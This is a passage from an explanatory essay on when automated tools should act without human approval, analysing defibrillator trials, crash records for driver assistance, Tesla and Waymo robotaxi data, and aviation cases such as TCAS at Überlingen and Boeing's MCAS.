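Waiting also does harm, because each minute of delay before the shock lowers the chance of survival by 3 to 6 per cent, according to Smyth and colleagues. Unlike a driver approaching an obstacle, the rescuer has no sharp deadline.

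### Does the button keep people safe?

Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues (2008), in *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation by untrained lay rescuers*, studied the risk of accidental shocks. They randomised 176 untrained people to use either the fully automatic or the semi-automatic version of the same AED on a manikin while a bystander held the manikin's upper arm. They then checked the videos to see who was touching the manikin at the moment of the shock.

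| | Fully automatic (68 people) | Semi-automatic (82 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander clear of the manikin | 37% | 23% |
| Rescuer and bystander both clear | 34% | 18% |

The difference in the second row is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the difference in the first row falls just short (p = 0.07). Rescuers stayed clear in 65 per cent of all cases, with no difference between the versions.

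The only thing the rescuer could judge better than the defibrillator was whether anyone was touching the manikin. Yet in about four out of five semi-automatic cases, she pressed the shock button while somebody was touching it. The automatic version, which gives the shock without anyone's approval, also did poorly, but not as badly.

Hosmans and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The automatic AED gave extra voice instructions, and people using the semi-automatic one interacted less with the bystander, perhaps because they were concentrating on the button. If the instructions explain it, a manufacturer could add them to the semi-automatic version and keep the button. The experiment compared two complete products, so it can't separate the effect of the button from that of the extra instructions.

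The exclusions also weaken the result. The researchers excluded 11 cases for technical problems and 15 for protocol violations, leaving 150 people in the analysis. If 88 people were randomly assigned to each group, 20 of the 26 exclusions came from the automatic group. Had all 20 been unsafe, that group's figure would drop from 34 to 26 per cent, and the difference would no longer be significant. That assumption is pessimistic, but the study is better evidence that removing the button did no harm than that it helped, and Hosmans and colleagues word their main conclusion this way.

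### Which version is faster?

Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, found that the fully automatic version was slower than the semi-automatic one, even though it doesn't wait for the user. They tested 236 first-year medical students in Aachen during their first weeks of study. Half used a fully automatic training AED and half used a semi-automatic one, neither of which gives any current. The students tried the device once with no instruction, attended a 15-minute lecture during the following week, and then tried it again.

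| | Semi-automatic | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to shock, before the lecture | 77.5 seconds | 85.2 seconds |
| Average time to shock, after the lecture | 55.0 seconds | 59.6 seconds |
| Delivered a shock safely, before the lecture | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| Delivered a shock safely, after the lecture | 95.8% | 97.5% |

The device's timing explains part of the difference. The semi-automatic version was ready to shock 18 seconds after it began reading the rhythm, while the automatic one always shocked after 21. A device that shocks by itself has to leave time for people to move away, but an alert user can press the button as soon as the device is ready. Those 3 seconds account for less than half of the gap on the first attempt, and Beckers and colleagues suspect that the voice prompts caused at least some of the rest.

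Average times also don't show how slow the slowest users are. *Semi-Automatic vs. Fully Automatic AEDs*, a web page by the defibrillator maker Avive, gives timings for two groups the same size as those of Hosmans and colleagues. From attaching the pads to the first shock, the automatic group took 22 seconds on average and the semi-automatic group 24. But the automatic times ranged from 18 to 29 seconds, and the semi-automatic ones from 11 to 99. A company's web page is weak evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect, since having to press a button lets quick users give the shock sooner but also lets a few users delay it for a long time.

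On the second attempt in Aachen, three students using the automatic version, which had no shock button, became confused by the voice prompts, looked for a button, and switched the device off. Everyone using the semi-automatic version delivered a shock, but by the study's counts five of them were touching the manikin when they did. For a real patient in ventricular fibrillation, missing a shock would be much worse than being touched during one. The numbers are too small to show whether either version is more prone to such failures in general, but they do show that people can stop a fully automated tool from working because they expect to have a part in operating it.

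### What did fifteen minutes of instruction change?

After the lecture, the students' average time to shock fell from 81.2 to 56.8 seconds, a gain of 24 seconds, compared with a difference of 5 to 8 seconds between the two versions. The slowest student improved even more, from 178 seconds to 95. The share who placed the pads correctly rose from 86 to 93 per cent. (Beckers and colleagues also write that everybody delivered the shock in under a minute after instruction, which their own slowest time contradicts.)

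The lecture covered why a fast shock matters, where the pads go, how defibrillators generally work and how to stay safe. It didn't teach students to read a heart rhythm or give details of the particular device. Nothing in it required rescuers to check the device's decision more thoroughly, so it could make them both faster and safer. But every student had also used the device a week earlier, so some of the improvement must be due to practice, and no group repeated the attempt without the lecture to show how much. The second attempt also came too soon to show how long the gain lasts, which Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2007) studied in *Retention of skills in medical students following minimal theoretical instructions*.

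Good design can help untrained people use a defibrillator. *Automated external defibrillator use by untrained bystanders* (2004) reports a randomised trial in which 64 volunteers each used one of four AED models on a manikin. With two of the models, about half of the pads did not reach the manikin's skin, because people left the lining on, stuck the pads over clothing or never opened the packet. With the other two, every pad reached the skin, though users of one model misplaced the pads 56 per cent of the time. Both automatic and semi-automatic AEDs need their pads on bare skin to work, however accurately they analyse heart rhythms.

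### What happens in real cardiac arrests?

*Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,114 recordings from AEDs used between 2012 and 2014 in real emergencies, rather than in simulations, where people know that nobody will die. The devices advised a shock 1,091 times, and in 59 of these cases (5 per cent) no shock followed. The operator failed to deliver it in 33 cases, somebody removed the AED in 17, the operator pressed the "off" button in 8, and one case had another cause.

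A fully automatic AED would presumably have delivered most of those 33 shocks, though it couldn't have helped once the pads were off. It also wouldn't have prevented the 34 cases in which an operator's mistake led the device to give wrong advice, which can happen when someone continues chest compressions while it analyses the rhythm. Zijlstra and colleagues write that fully automatic AEDs may prevent most errors, which is plausible for the undelivered shocks but not for all 93 errors they attribute to operators or circumstances.

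Some of the operators who gave no shock when the AED advised one may have been right. In the study, patients were in a shockable rhythm 1,073 times and received no shock in 67 of those cases. The AED had wrongly advised against a shock in 26 of the 67, and in the other 41 it correctly advised a shock that nobody gave. Operators left 59 advised shocks undelivered in total, so the remaining 18 must have been needless.

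| The AED's advice to shock | Times given | No shock followed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,047 | 41 (4%) |
| Wrong | 44 | 18 (41%) |

In these figures, operators stopped needless shocks at ten times the rate they stopped needed ones. This could reflect fairly good reviewing, but they may not have been judging the shocks at all. Someone still pressing on the chest can both spoil the reading and miss the instruction to shock, and a patient who starts to move gives people a good reason to pull off the pads.

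Even taken at face value, preventing 18 needless shocks did not justify missing 41 needed ones. It would have done so only if a needless shock did more than 2.3 times as much harm as a missed one. Of the 44 times the AED wrongly advised a shock, only two led to a shock that changed the patient's heart rhythm. A missed shock can still be given later, because the AED reads the rhythm again after a set interval, but the patient loses that time.

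An earlier Boston study, *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001), found even more one-sided errors. Of the 132 errors among 3,448 heart rhythms, two were needless shocks and 130 were missed shocks. Of the missed shocks, 70 were due to the operator and 55 to the device. Patients who needed a shock got one 81 per cent of the time. Without the operators' errors, the figure would have been about 91 per cent.

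### Did automatic defibrillators save more lives?

Only one of these studies compares patient survival with the two types of defibrillator. In *In-Field Comparison between Fully Automatic and Semi-Automatic Defibrillators*, Bocka and Swor (2012) looked at ambulance crews in neighbouring communities, some using fully automatic devices and others semi-automatic ones. The study is older than its 2012 online publication date. Once the leads were in place, the automatic devices took an average of 16.6 seconds to deliver a shock and the semi-automatic ones took 44.3 seconds. In the automatic group, 26 per cent of patients survived to leave hospital, compared with none in the semi-automatic group (p = 0.04).

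The faster shock can't explain such a gap. Crews with automatic devices delivered it about 28 seconds sooner. At a loss of 3 to 6 per cent a minute, that would raise survival by 1 to 3 percentage points. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* (Martínez-Rubio and Barón-Esquivias, 2004) gives an older estimate of 7 to 10 per cent a minute, which would make the gain 3 to 5 points and still leave about 20 points of the gap unexplained.

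Chance may well explain the difference in survival. Five survivors among 19 patients against none among 19 would give almost the same percentages and a similar p value, so the groups were probably small. With groups of that size, one survivor in the semi-automatic group would raise the p value to 0.18. The communities were also not assigned at random. Although they were similar in response times, patients' ages and several other respects, they could still have differed in the quality of their hospitals or in how often bystanders gave chest compressions. The semi-automatic devices were better at detecting ventricular fibrillation, which ought to have favoured their patients. Bocka and Swor's timings deserve more confidence than their survival figures, and they concluded only that the two types needed further comparison.

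Hospitals have also tried defibrillators that need no rescuer. Martínez-Rubio and Barón-Esquivias describe a trial in which 117 patients wore the pads in advance, connected to a device that monitored them and could deliver a shock by itself. It responded in 14.4 seconds on average and ended all 35 of the sustained arrhythmias it treated, with no complications. By comparison, a Swedish study they cite found a median delay to the first shock of one minute on monitored wards and five minutes elsewhere in the hospital. The trial shows that the device works, but without a comparison group it can't show how many lives the device would save.

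Doctors still had some control, because they programmed each device beforehand. They could set a delay of 10 seconds to 10 minutes before the shock, and the device cancelled the shock if the heart recovered in that time. In one case, with a one-minute delay, a patient's dangerous rhythm stopped by itself after 24 seconds, so the device gave no shock.

### What do the guidelines recommend?

The European guidelines by Smyth and colleagues recommend using AEDs of either type, but come close to preferring the fully automatic version. They state that simulations suggest it increases safety, reduces error and shortens the time to a shock. For this they cite only Hosmans and colleagues and *A study comparing the usability of fully automatic versus semi-automatic defibrillation* (Monsieurs, Vogels and colleagues, 2005), an experiment with untrained nursing students. They leave out the larger experiment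 in Aachen, where the semi-automatic version was faster.

Resuscitation Council UK's *Adult basic life support guidelines* (2025) likewise describe both versions without recommending one over the other. They advise that signs on AEDs state that no training is needed, and they rate the risk of an accidental shock to the rescuer as low. Smyth and colleagues report that a review of harm to rescuers found very few cases.

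With evidence this thin, it is reasonable for the guidelines not to insist on either type. The choice matters less than whether anybody fetches an AED. According to the trade publication EMS1, the American Heart Association reports that only 12.6 per cent of people whose hearts stopped in a public place had an AED applied, so replacing every semi-automatic device with a fully automatic one would not help the other 87 per cent.

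### Which of these findings apply to other tools?

Defibrillators are a strong example in favor of letting a tool act alone, but they have several advantages that other tools lack. An AED only decides whether a heart rhythm calls for a shock, and researchers can check its decisions against recordings from thousands of real cases. Delay is dangerous and a needless shock usually does little harm, so a missed action counts far more than a needless one in the loss formulas. A tool with all of these features probably shouldn't wait for an untrained person's approval.

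The rescuer's earlier decision also makes the device safer. People attach an AED only to someone who has collapsed and isn't breathing normally, so it doesn't have to screen healthy people for the few who need a shock. Nobody does a similar check before the firm's ransomware program runs, so more of its alerts are likely to be false.

Criminals also rewrite their software to evade that program, whereas ventricular fibrillation doesn't change to evade an AED. A good record last year is therefore weaker evidence of how the program will perform this year than it would be for an AED. An AED's mistake also affects only one patient, while a mistaken disconnection can affect the whole firm.

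The result on bystander safety is harder to apply elsewhere. Users in those experiments had no information about the diagnosis that the device lacked, and their only advantage was that they could see who was touching the patient. An analyst who knows when the backup runs, by contrast, has evidence about the decision. We can't estimate from the defibrillator studies how often the analyst would use that evidence, but they show that people in a hurry may not act on relevant information even when it is in plain view.

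The automatic AED can't detect whether everyone is standing clear, so it plays a warning and gives people a few seconds to move away. This works because the people in danger can hear the warning and know how to protect themselves. Other tools could use the same method under those conditions. For example, a factory machine might sound a horn before it starts to move. A warning would not help the passengers of an airliner that an air-defence battery has mistaken for a missile.

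## What do crash records show about drivers who supervise and cars that drive themselves?

Drivers and machines share the work on public roads in three ways. In a car with automatic emergency braking, a person drives and the car brakes if she doesn't. In a car with partial automation, the car steers and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead while she watches and corrects it. In a robotaxi, nobody needs to sit at the wheel. Crash records cover all three and show how people behave outside experiments, when they have no reason to expect a test.

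SAE International, a standards body, classifies driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, or partial automation, the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver can stop watching but must take over when alerted. At Level 4, the car needs no driver while it stays within a defined area. Emergency braking doesn't count as driving automation on this scale because it acts only momentarily.

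### When the car backs up the driver

An emergency braking system uses radar or cameras to track the distance to whatever is ahead. When a collision is close, it warns the driver, and most systems then brake if she doesn't respond. She does all the driving until then, but while the system brakes, the car is a fully automated tool.

A warning alone reduces rear-end crashes by 27 per cent, and a warning with automatic braking halves them, according to Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Cars with the two systems may have differed in other ways, but the difference is consistent with the simulation by Inagaki and Furukawa, in which an alert alone led to more crashes than an alert with braking. Mueller also points out that many drivers who drift out of their lane are asleep or otherwise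 incapacitated, so they can't use a warning at all.

Automatic emergency braking does nothing on an ordinary trip, so drivers have little chance to become complacent about it. They still have to steer and brake, which keeps them watching the road. Most drivers also leave the system switched on. Researchers who checked more than 2,000 cars arriving at American dealerships in 2023 found it active in 93 per cent. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), will require it on nearly all new light vehicles by September 2029.

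### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Partial automation makes the driver the supervisor, and its benefit is much harder to find. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) examined crashes that police in 17 US states recorded between 2013 and 2022, involving Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini cars from model years 2013 to 2017. Some of the cars had partial automation, and others had only crash-avoidance systems, such as emergency braking or a system that steers a drifting car back into its lane.

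She counted only the crashes that partial automation might prevent, where the car ran into the vehicle ahead or drifted out of its lane. She divided the number of crashes by the miles the cars had travelled and adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the state and the model year. She then compared motorways, where drivers mostly use partial automation, with roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where they rarely do.

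For the Rogues, the table shows how much lower the crash rate was with partial automation than with crash avoidance alone. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Type of crash | Motorways | Roads of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 26% lower (0 to 45) | 43% lower (20 to 59) |
| Drifting out of the lane | 25% lower (0 to 44) | 31% lower (7 to 49) |

Cars with partial automation did better in the motorway column, but something else about these cars or their owners may explain the difference, because it was at least as large on slow roads, where the system was probably off. Better headlights are one possible explanation. Rogues of that period had poor headlights unless the buyer paid for a better package, and according to IIHS (2024), the cars with partial automation were more likely to have the better ones. Consistent with this explanation, the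 difference in lane-departure crashes was larger in the dark. Among the BMWs, partial automation made no significant difference to lane-departure crashes.

The crash-avoidance systems did better. Rogues with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49 per cent less often on motorways than Rogues without it. (Cicchino's discussion gives 51 per cent, but her rate ratio of 0.51 means 49 per cent fewer crashes.) IIHS president David Harkey concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

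That may be true, but the study couldn't have detected a modest benefit. Cicchino knew which cars had the system but not whether it was on when they crashed. In one field test she cites, Volvo drivers used theirs for only 8 to 20 per cent of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If a system is on for a fifth of those miles and halves the crashes during that time, the total falls by 10 per cent, well within her margin of error. If it instead raised crashes by half while on, the total would rise by 10 per cent, and she would probably have missed that too.

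The slow-road comparison also has a weakness, because Cicchino had each group's total mileage but couldn't split it by type of road. If people who buy partial automation do more of their driving on motorways, her method makes the system look less useful on motorways than it is, and more useful on slow roads. That could produce the pattern in the table even if the system worked.

These cars are also old designs. Mueller's overview, which includes research from the summer of 2026, still concludes that nobody knows whether partial automation improves safety. Most of the newer figures come from Tesla, which publishes crash rates for its own systems. Cicchino cites a 2024 analysis by Goodall, who adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of motorway driving and found that the rates with and without Autopilot were closer than the company had reported. According to a 2026 letter from Senator Markey's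 office, Tesla's automatic reporting system also receives nothing when a crash destroys the equipment that transmits a car's data, so the worst crashes are the most likely to be missing.

In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the critical blogger Motorhead (2026) counts 950 crashes between January and September 2026 in which an airbag deployed in a Tesla with driver assistance, more than twice as many as a year earlier. He argues that crashes rose faster than mileage. He also notes that a growing share of the driving was in cities, which are harder to drive in than motorways, so the rise doesn't show that the software or its supervisors got worse.

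### Why don't supervising drivers step in?

The largest record of supervising drivers who failed to step in comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The agency closed the investigation in April 2024 after nearly three years. According to InsideEVs, the agency examined 956 crashes and found trends in 467 of them. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that in 211 of those 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle when an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. In 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. In the other 145, it left the road because of poor grip.

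In 78 crashes, drivers had at least five seconds to respond and neither braked nor steered, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*. Five seconds is nearly twice the average takeover time in the simulator studies. Many of these drivers could probably have responded in time if they had started when the hazard came into view, but they either didn't notice it or expected the car to deal with it.

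Crash records can't show how often supervision fails, because they leave out drivers who look up and brake in time. The files would contain the same 78 crashes even if drivers had caught 99 of every 100 hazards. The records do show that drivers sometimes don't respond even when they have five seconds to do so.

NHTSA blamed Autopilot's design because the system did much of the driving but little to make sure the driver was paying attention. It said this mismatch left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. In December 2023, Tesla had recalled more than 2 million cars, nearly all it had on American roads, for a software update with stronger warnings. According to NHTSA's summary of the recall filing, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls might in some circumstances be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. NHTSA then opened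 a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, and listed 20 crashes of the same three kinds in the opening document.

Warnings can make a driver look at the road, but looking doesn't always prevent a crash. Mueller cites a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues, who tested drivers in a Volvo that steered itself. Almost 30 per cent of them let the car hit an object. According to Mueller, people who trust a system too much may not intervene even when they see the danger. A camera that checks whether the driver's eyes are on the road would not have warned a driver who was watching the object come closer.

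NHTSA has since turned to a newer Tesla system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is also Level 2 despite its name. By July 2026, it had upgraded one of its FSD investigations to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) explains that investigators want to know whether FSD detects poor visibility and alerts the driver in time. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the investigation covers more than 3.2 million cars and that NHTSA found crashes in which drivers got no timely warning. FSD relies entirely on cameras, so fog can weaken it just when the driver most needs an alert. The driver can see fog for herself but, like the pilots who could feel the ice on their aircraft, may not act on that evidence.

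A second investigation concerns FSD running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that the investigation covers 2.9 million cars and that NHTSA had 62 complaints by December 2025. Many drivers said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. A driver whose car slows for a red light and then pulls away has perhaps a second or two to realise that it isn't going to wait.

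Outsiders can't easily work out what went wrong in individual crashes. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in the federal records in November 2026, but the public can learn little from them because the records are redacted.

### Cars that ask the driver to take over

A Level 3 car is meant to let the driver read or answer emails instead of watching constantly, until it alerts her to take over. The manufacturer has to make sure that the alert comes early enough. The car must therefore detect in good time that it is about to need help, and investigators doubt that FSD can do this.

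Level 3 cars were very rare in July 2026, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Mercedes-Benz was the first company to sell one in the United States, in the 2024 model year. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported in 2026 that authorities allowed it only on certain roads in California and Nevada. Because so few Level 3 cars are on the road, crash records contain almost no information about them, and the takeover experiments remain the main evidence.

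### How safe are cars with no driver?

Waymo runs Level 4 robotaxis in several American cities and publishes how many miles they drive without a person at the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), compared 56.7 million of those miles with human driving in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving an injury, a serious injury or an airbag. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where the rate of injury crashes was 96 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval, 87 to 99). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

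The company's website has since extended the count to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. Waymo gives the results as percentages and differences, which imply roughly these numbers of crashes:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

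An outside check matters because Waymo's staff chose the method and the result is good for the company's business. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did such a check for IIHS in *Rise of the machines*, which is still awaiting peer review. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial bumps to NHTSA, whereas human drivers often don't tell the police about more serious crashes. The three researchers therefore read the description of every crash and kept only the 22 per cent that they judged a reasonable person would have reported. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent lower than the human rate (95 per cent confidence interval, 60 to 75), and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

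The check is only partly independent because it relies on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash descriptions. But IIHS calculated the human rates itself, and in one city they differ a lot from the human rates Waymo uses. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo's cars (company figure) | Human drivers (company figure) | Human drivers (IIHS figure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
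| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the gap between the two figures for human drivers is about as large as Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would produce. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. In San Francisco, the same correction would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because Waymo weights its figure towards the crowded districts where its cars drive most, while IIHS averaged over a wider urban area. This weighting is reasonable, but Waymo's claim of 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco depends heavily on it.

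A harsher test compares Waymo's own crash rates with the uncorrected IIHS figures. It is unfair to Waymo because it counts unreported crashes for the robotaxis but not for human drivers. The periods and areas also don't match exactly. Waymo's rate is still between 47 and 63 per cent lower in all four cities. The size of the advantage is debatable, but only a large error would eliminate it.

### What the Waymo figures leave out

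Deaths are too rare to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers yet. IIHS found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 over that distance, with a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo's website covers more miles but combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show how the death rates compare.

Waymo also chooses where it drives. The comparisons exclude motorways, and its cities get almost no snow. Nearly half of its police-reportable crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, which suggests it did more of its driving on slow streets. But more of its crashes happened in the dark. Nobody can adjust for these differences properly without mileage data for each kind of road.

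About half of the Waymo cars in those crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. That explains part of the reduction in injuries but not the reduction in crashes of all kinds. Averages for human drivers include people who were drunk, drowsy or distracted. Teoh and colleagues didn't compare Waymo with an alert, sober driver, and they note that beating such an average doesn't make a car "safe".

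A driverless car may still have human help. Waymo uses remote staff to assist its cars, and the federal database doesn't distinguish between advising a car remotely and steering it remotely. Remote staff can probably help a car that has stopped at a blocked road, but they are much less likely to prevent a collision that develops within a second or two.

The results also cover only one company, Waymo. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the same data but never published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Companies with poor records have less reason to publish, so Waymo may not be typical.

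### Tesla removes its supervisors

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025. At the IIHS rate for Austin, human drivers would have had about 1.7 police-reported crashes over that distance.

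The comparison with human drivers depends on how many of the nine crashes were serious enough to report to the police. If only 22 per cent were, as in the IIHS study, that would be about two crashes, close to the human rate. But NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, so the share is probably higher for these nine. Tesla's rate could be anything from about the human average to five times as high. The monitors didn't prevent these crashes, but nobody can tell how useful the monitors were without a record of the crashes they did prevent.

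Tesla then began removing the monitors. In July 2026, it claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). This is weak evidence of safety, even if "notable" means any crash that a person would report, because Austin's human drivers would have had about 1.3 such crashes over that distance and a one-in-four chance of having none.

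By August, Tesla's Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision (Bonk, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, 2026). On 3 September, Tesla put its Cybercab into service. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car met safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October, NHTSA began to assess a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

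The Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Webtekno. Four happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 kilometres an hour. The two with reported injuries happened with a test driver during high-speed trials, and speed is a much likelier reason for the injuries than supervision.

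### Would a supervisor make a driverless car safer?

No published study appears to compare supervised and driverless cars on the same roads. The Waymo studies compare driverless cars with human drivers, and Cicchino compared cars with and without partial automation. Neither comparison shows whether a supervisor improves on what the automation would do alone.

A driver who supervises a Nissan Rogue prevents a great many collisions, because the car can't handle many ordinary traffic situations by itself and would soon crash without a driver. That is true even if the two together do no better than a person who simply drives. Waymo's cars have different sensors and software, and the company designed them to work without a supervising driver, so the two results together don't show that supervisors are useless.

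Still, the IIHS data give some idea of how much a supervisor could improve a system as good as Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of its 64 police-reportable driverless crashes, and it was standing still in 28 of the 64. A perfect supervisor might have prevented most of the other ten and a few of the 54. But a real supervisor would also sometimes brake for no reason, which would make the car more likely to be hit from behind.

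Someone supervising a Waymo car would also have very little to keep her alert. If she supervised it for 12,000 miles a year, she would be in an injury crash about once every 120 years at Waymo's latest rate. Near misses would be more frequent, but she probably wouldn't be ready for them after months of uneventful driving.

Supervision may be least reliable for systems that fall between these two. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and its driver, who has learned to expect mistakes, misses one in 10,000. That leaves one uncorrected mistake per million miles. If an update reduces the car's mistakes to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses one in 20, there are five uncorrected mistakes per million miles. The trip is more dangerous even though the software makes a hundredth as many mistakes. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real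 ones, but the Autopilot crashes and the Volvo test show that attention can fall in this way.

Waymo could provide the best available comparison, because it has run its cars both with and without supervisors. IIHS counted 25 police-reportable crashes under supervision, in addition to the 64 driverless ones, but Waymo doesn't publish the supervised mileage. Even with that figure, the comparison would need care, since a company tends to use supervisors where its software is new or the streets are unfamiliar. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report supervised and driverless mileage separately, by location, every month.

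## What happens when trained crews share control in aircraft and air defence?

Few of the drivers in the crash records had any training in supervising an automated car. Airline pilots, fighter pilots and missile crews train for the job, rehearse emergencies and follow written procedures. Their accidents show how much of the problem remains when supervisors are trained.

### Collision warnings that pilots must follow

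Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will reach its closest point. It first alerts the pilots to the traffic. If the aircraft keep converging, a recorded voice tells the pilots to climb or descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". On most airliners TCAS can't move the controls, so a pilot has to fly the manoeuvre. The system's calculations assume that she starts within five seconds. TCAS chooses the manoeuvre and the pilot carries it out, the reverse of approval mode.

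This arrangement failed over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002. A Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same height, and the Swiss air traffic controller, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the same crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the crew kept descending, as did the Boeing's crew, who were following TCAS. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

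The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds after the TCAS instruction, which was ample time to climb but very little time to decide whether to follow TCAS or the controller. German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller couldn't resolve the conflict because his screen didn't show what TCAS had advised. Only the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. If they had ignored it and stayed level, the controller's instruction would probably have kept the aircraft apart. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do something else.

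Pilots don't always follow TCAS instructions. In 2007, Kuchar and Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported on radar recordings of pilots near Boston who had received them. Only 13 per cent responded as quickly and strongly as the system's designers assumed, while 63 per cent moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24 per cent moved in the opposite direction. Many of those who moved in the opposite direction had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they didn't need to obey. They may often have been right, since few TCAS instructions are given when the aircraft would otherwise collide, but a pilot can be just as sure after spotting the wrong aircraft.

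### A fighter that pulls up by itself

The US Air Force uses full automation for a similar emergency. Since 2014, many of its F-16 fighters have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. It acts without the pilot's approval because the pilot may be unconscious. Hard turns can drain blood from a pilot's brain, and in 2016 a student training in Arizona blacked out in one. His instructor radioed him to recover, but it was the automatic system that began to pull the aircraft out of its dive.

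Needless automatic pull-ups could ruin a low attack run, and pilots would soon switch off a system that kept making them. The engineers therefore made the system wait until the last second or two, later than a pilot who had seen the ground would normally pull up. By then, a pilot who is able to act has almost always done so, so the system rarely intervenes unless the pilot needs help. The pilot can prevent the intervention by pulling up earlier in the dive, without having to answer a prompt, and can also override it once it starts.

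The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving about ten aircraft in its first several years. Few tools work under such favourable conditions. Terrain doesn't move, nobody is disguising it, and a needless pull-up usually wastes only a few seconds.

### When the automation starts the emergency

On Boeing's 737 MAX, the automation created the danger. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software meant to keep the aircraft from pitching up into a stall, in which the wings lose lift. It relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down. If the pilots corrected this with the electric switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

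The pilots had the authority to override MCAS, and they could stop it for good by cutting power to the motor it used. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed they would recognise the problem and counter it in about four seconds. According to Kahn and colleagues, the company had not explained the new software well to pilots, and the US National Transportation Safety Board later found that crews had not responded as Boeing assumed. The false reading also set off other alarms, so the crews had several apparent faults to sort out at once. On Flight 610, the crew raised the nose more than twenty times but never cut power to the motor, so each override lasted only seconds.

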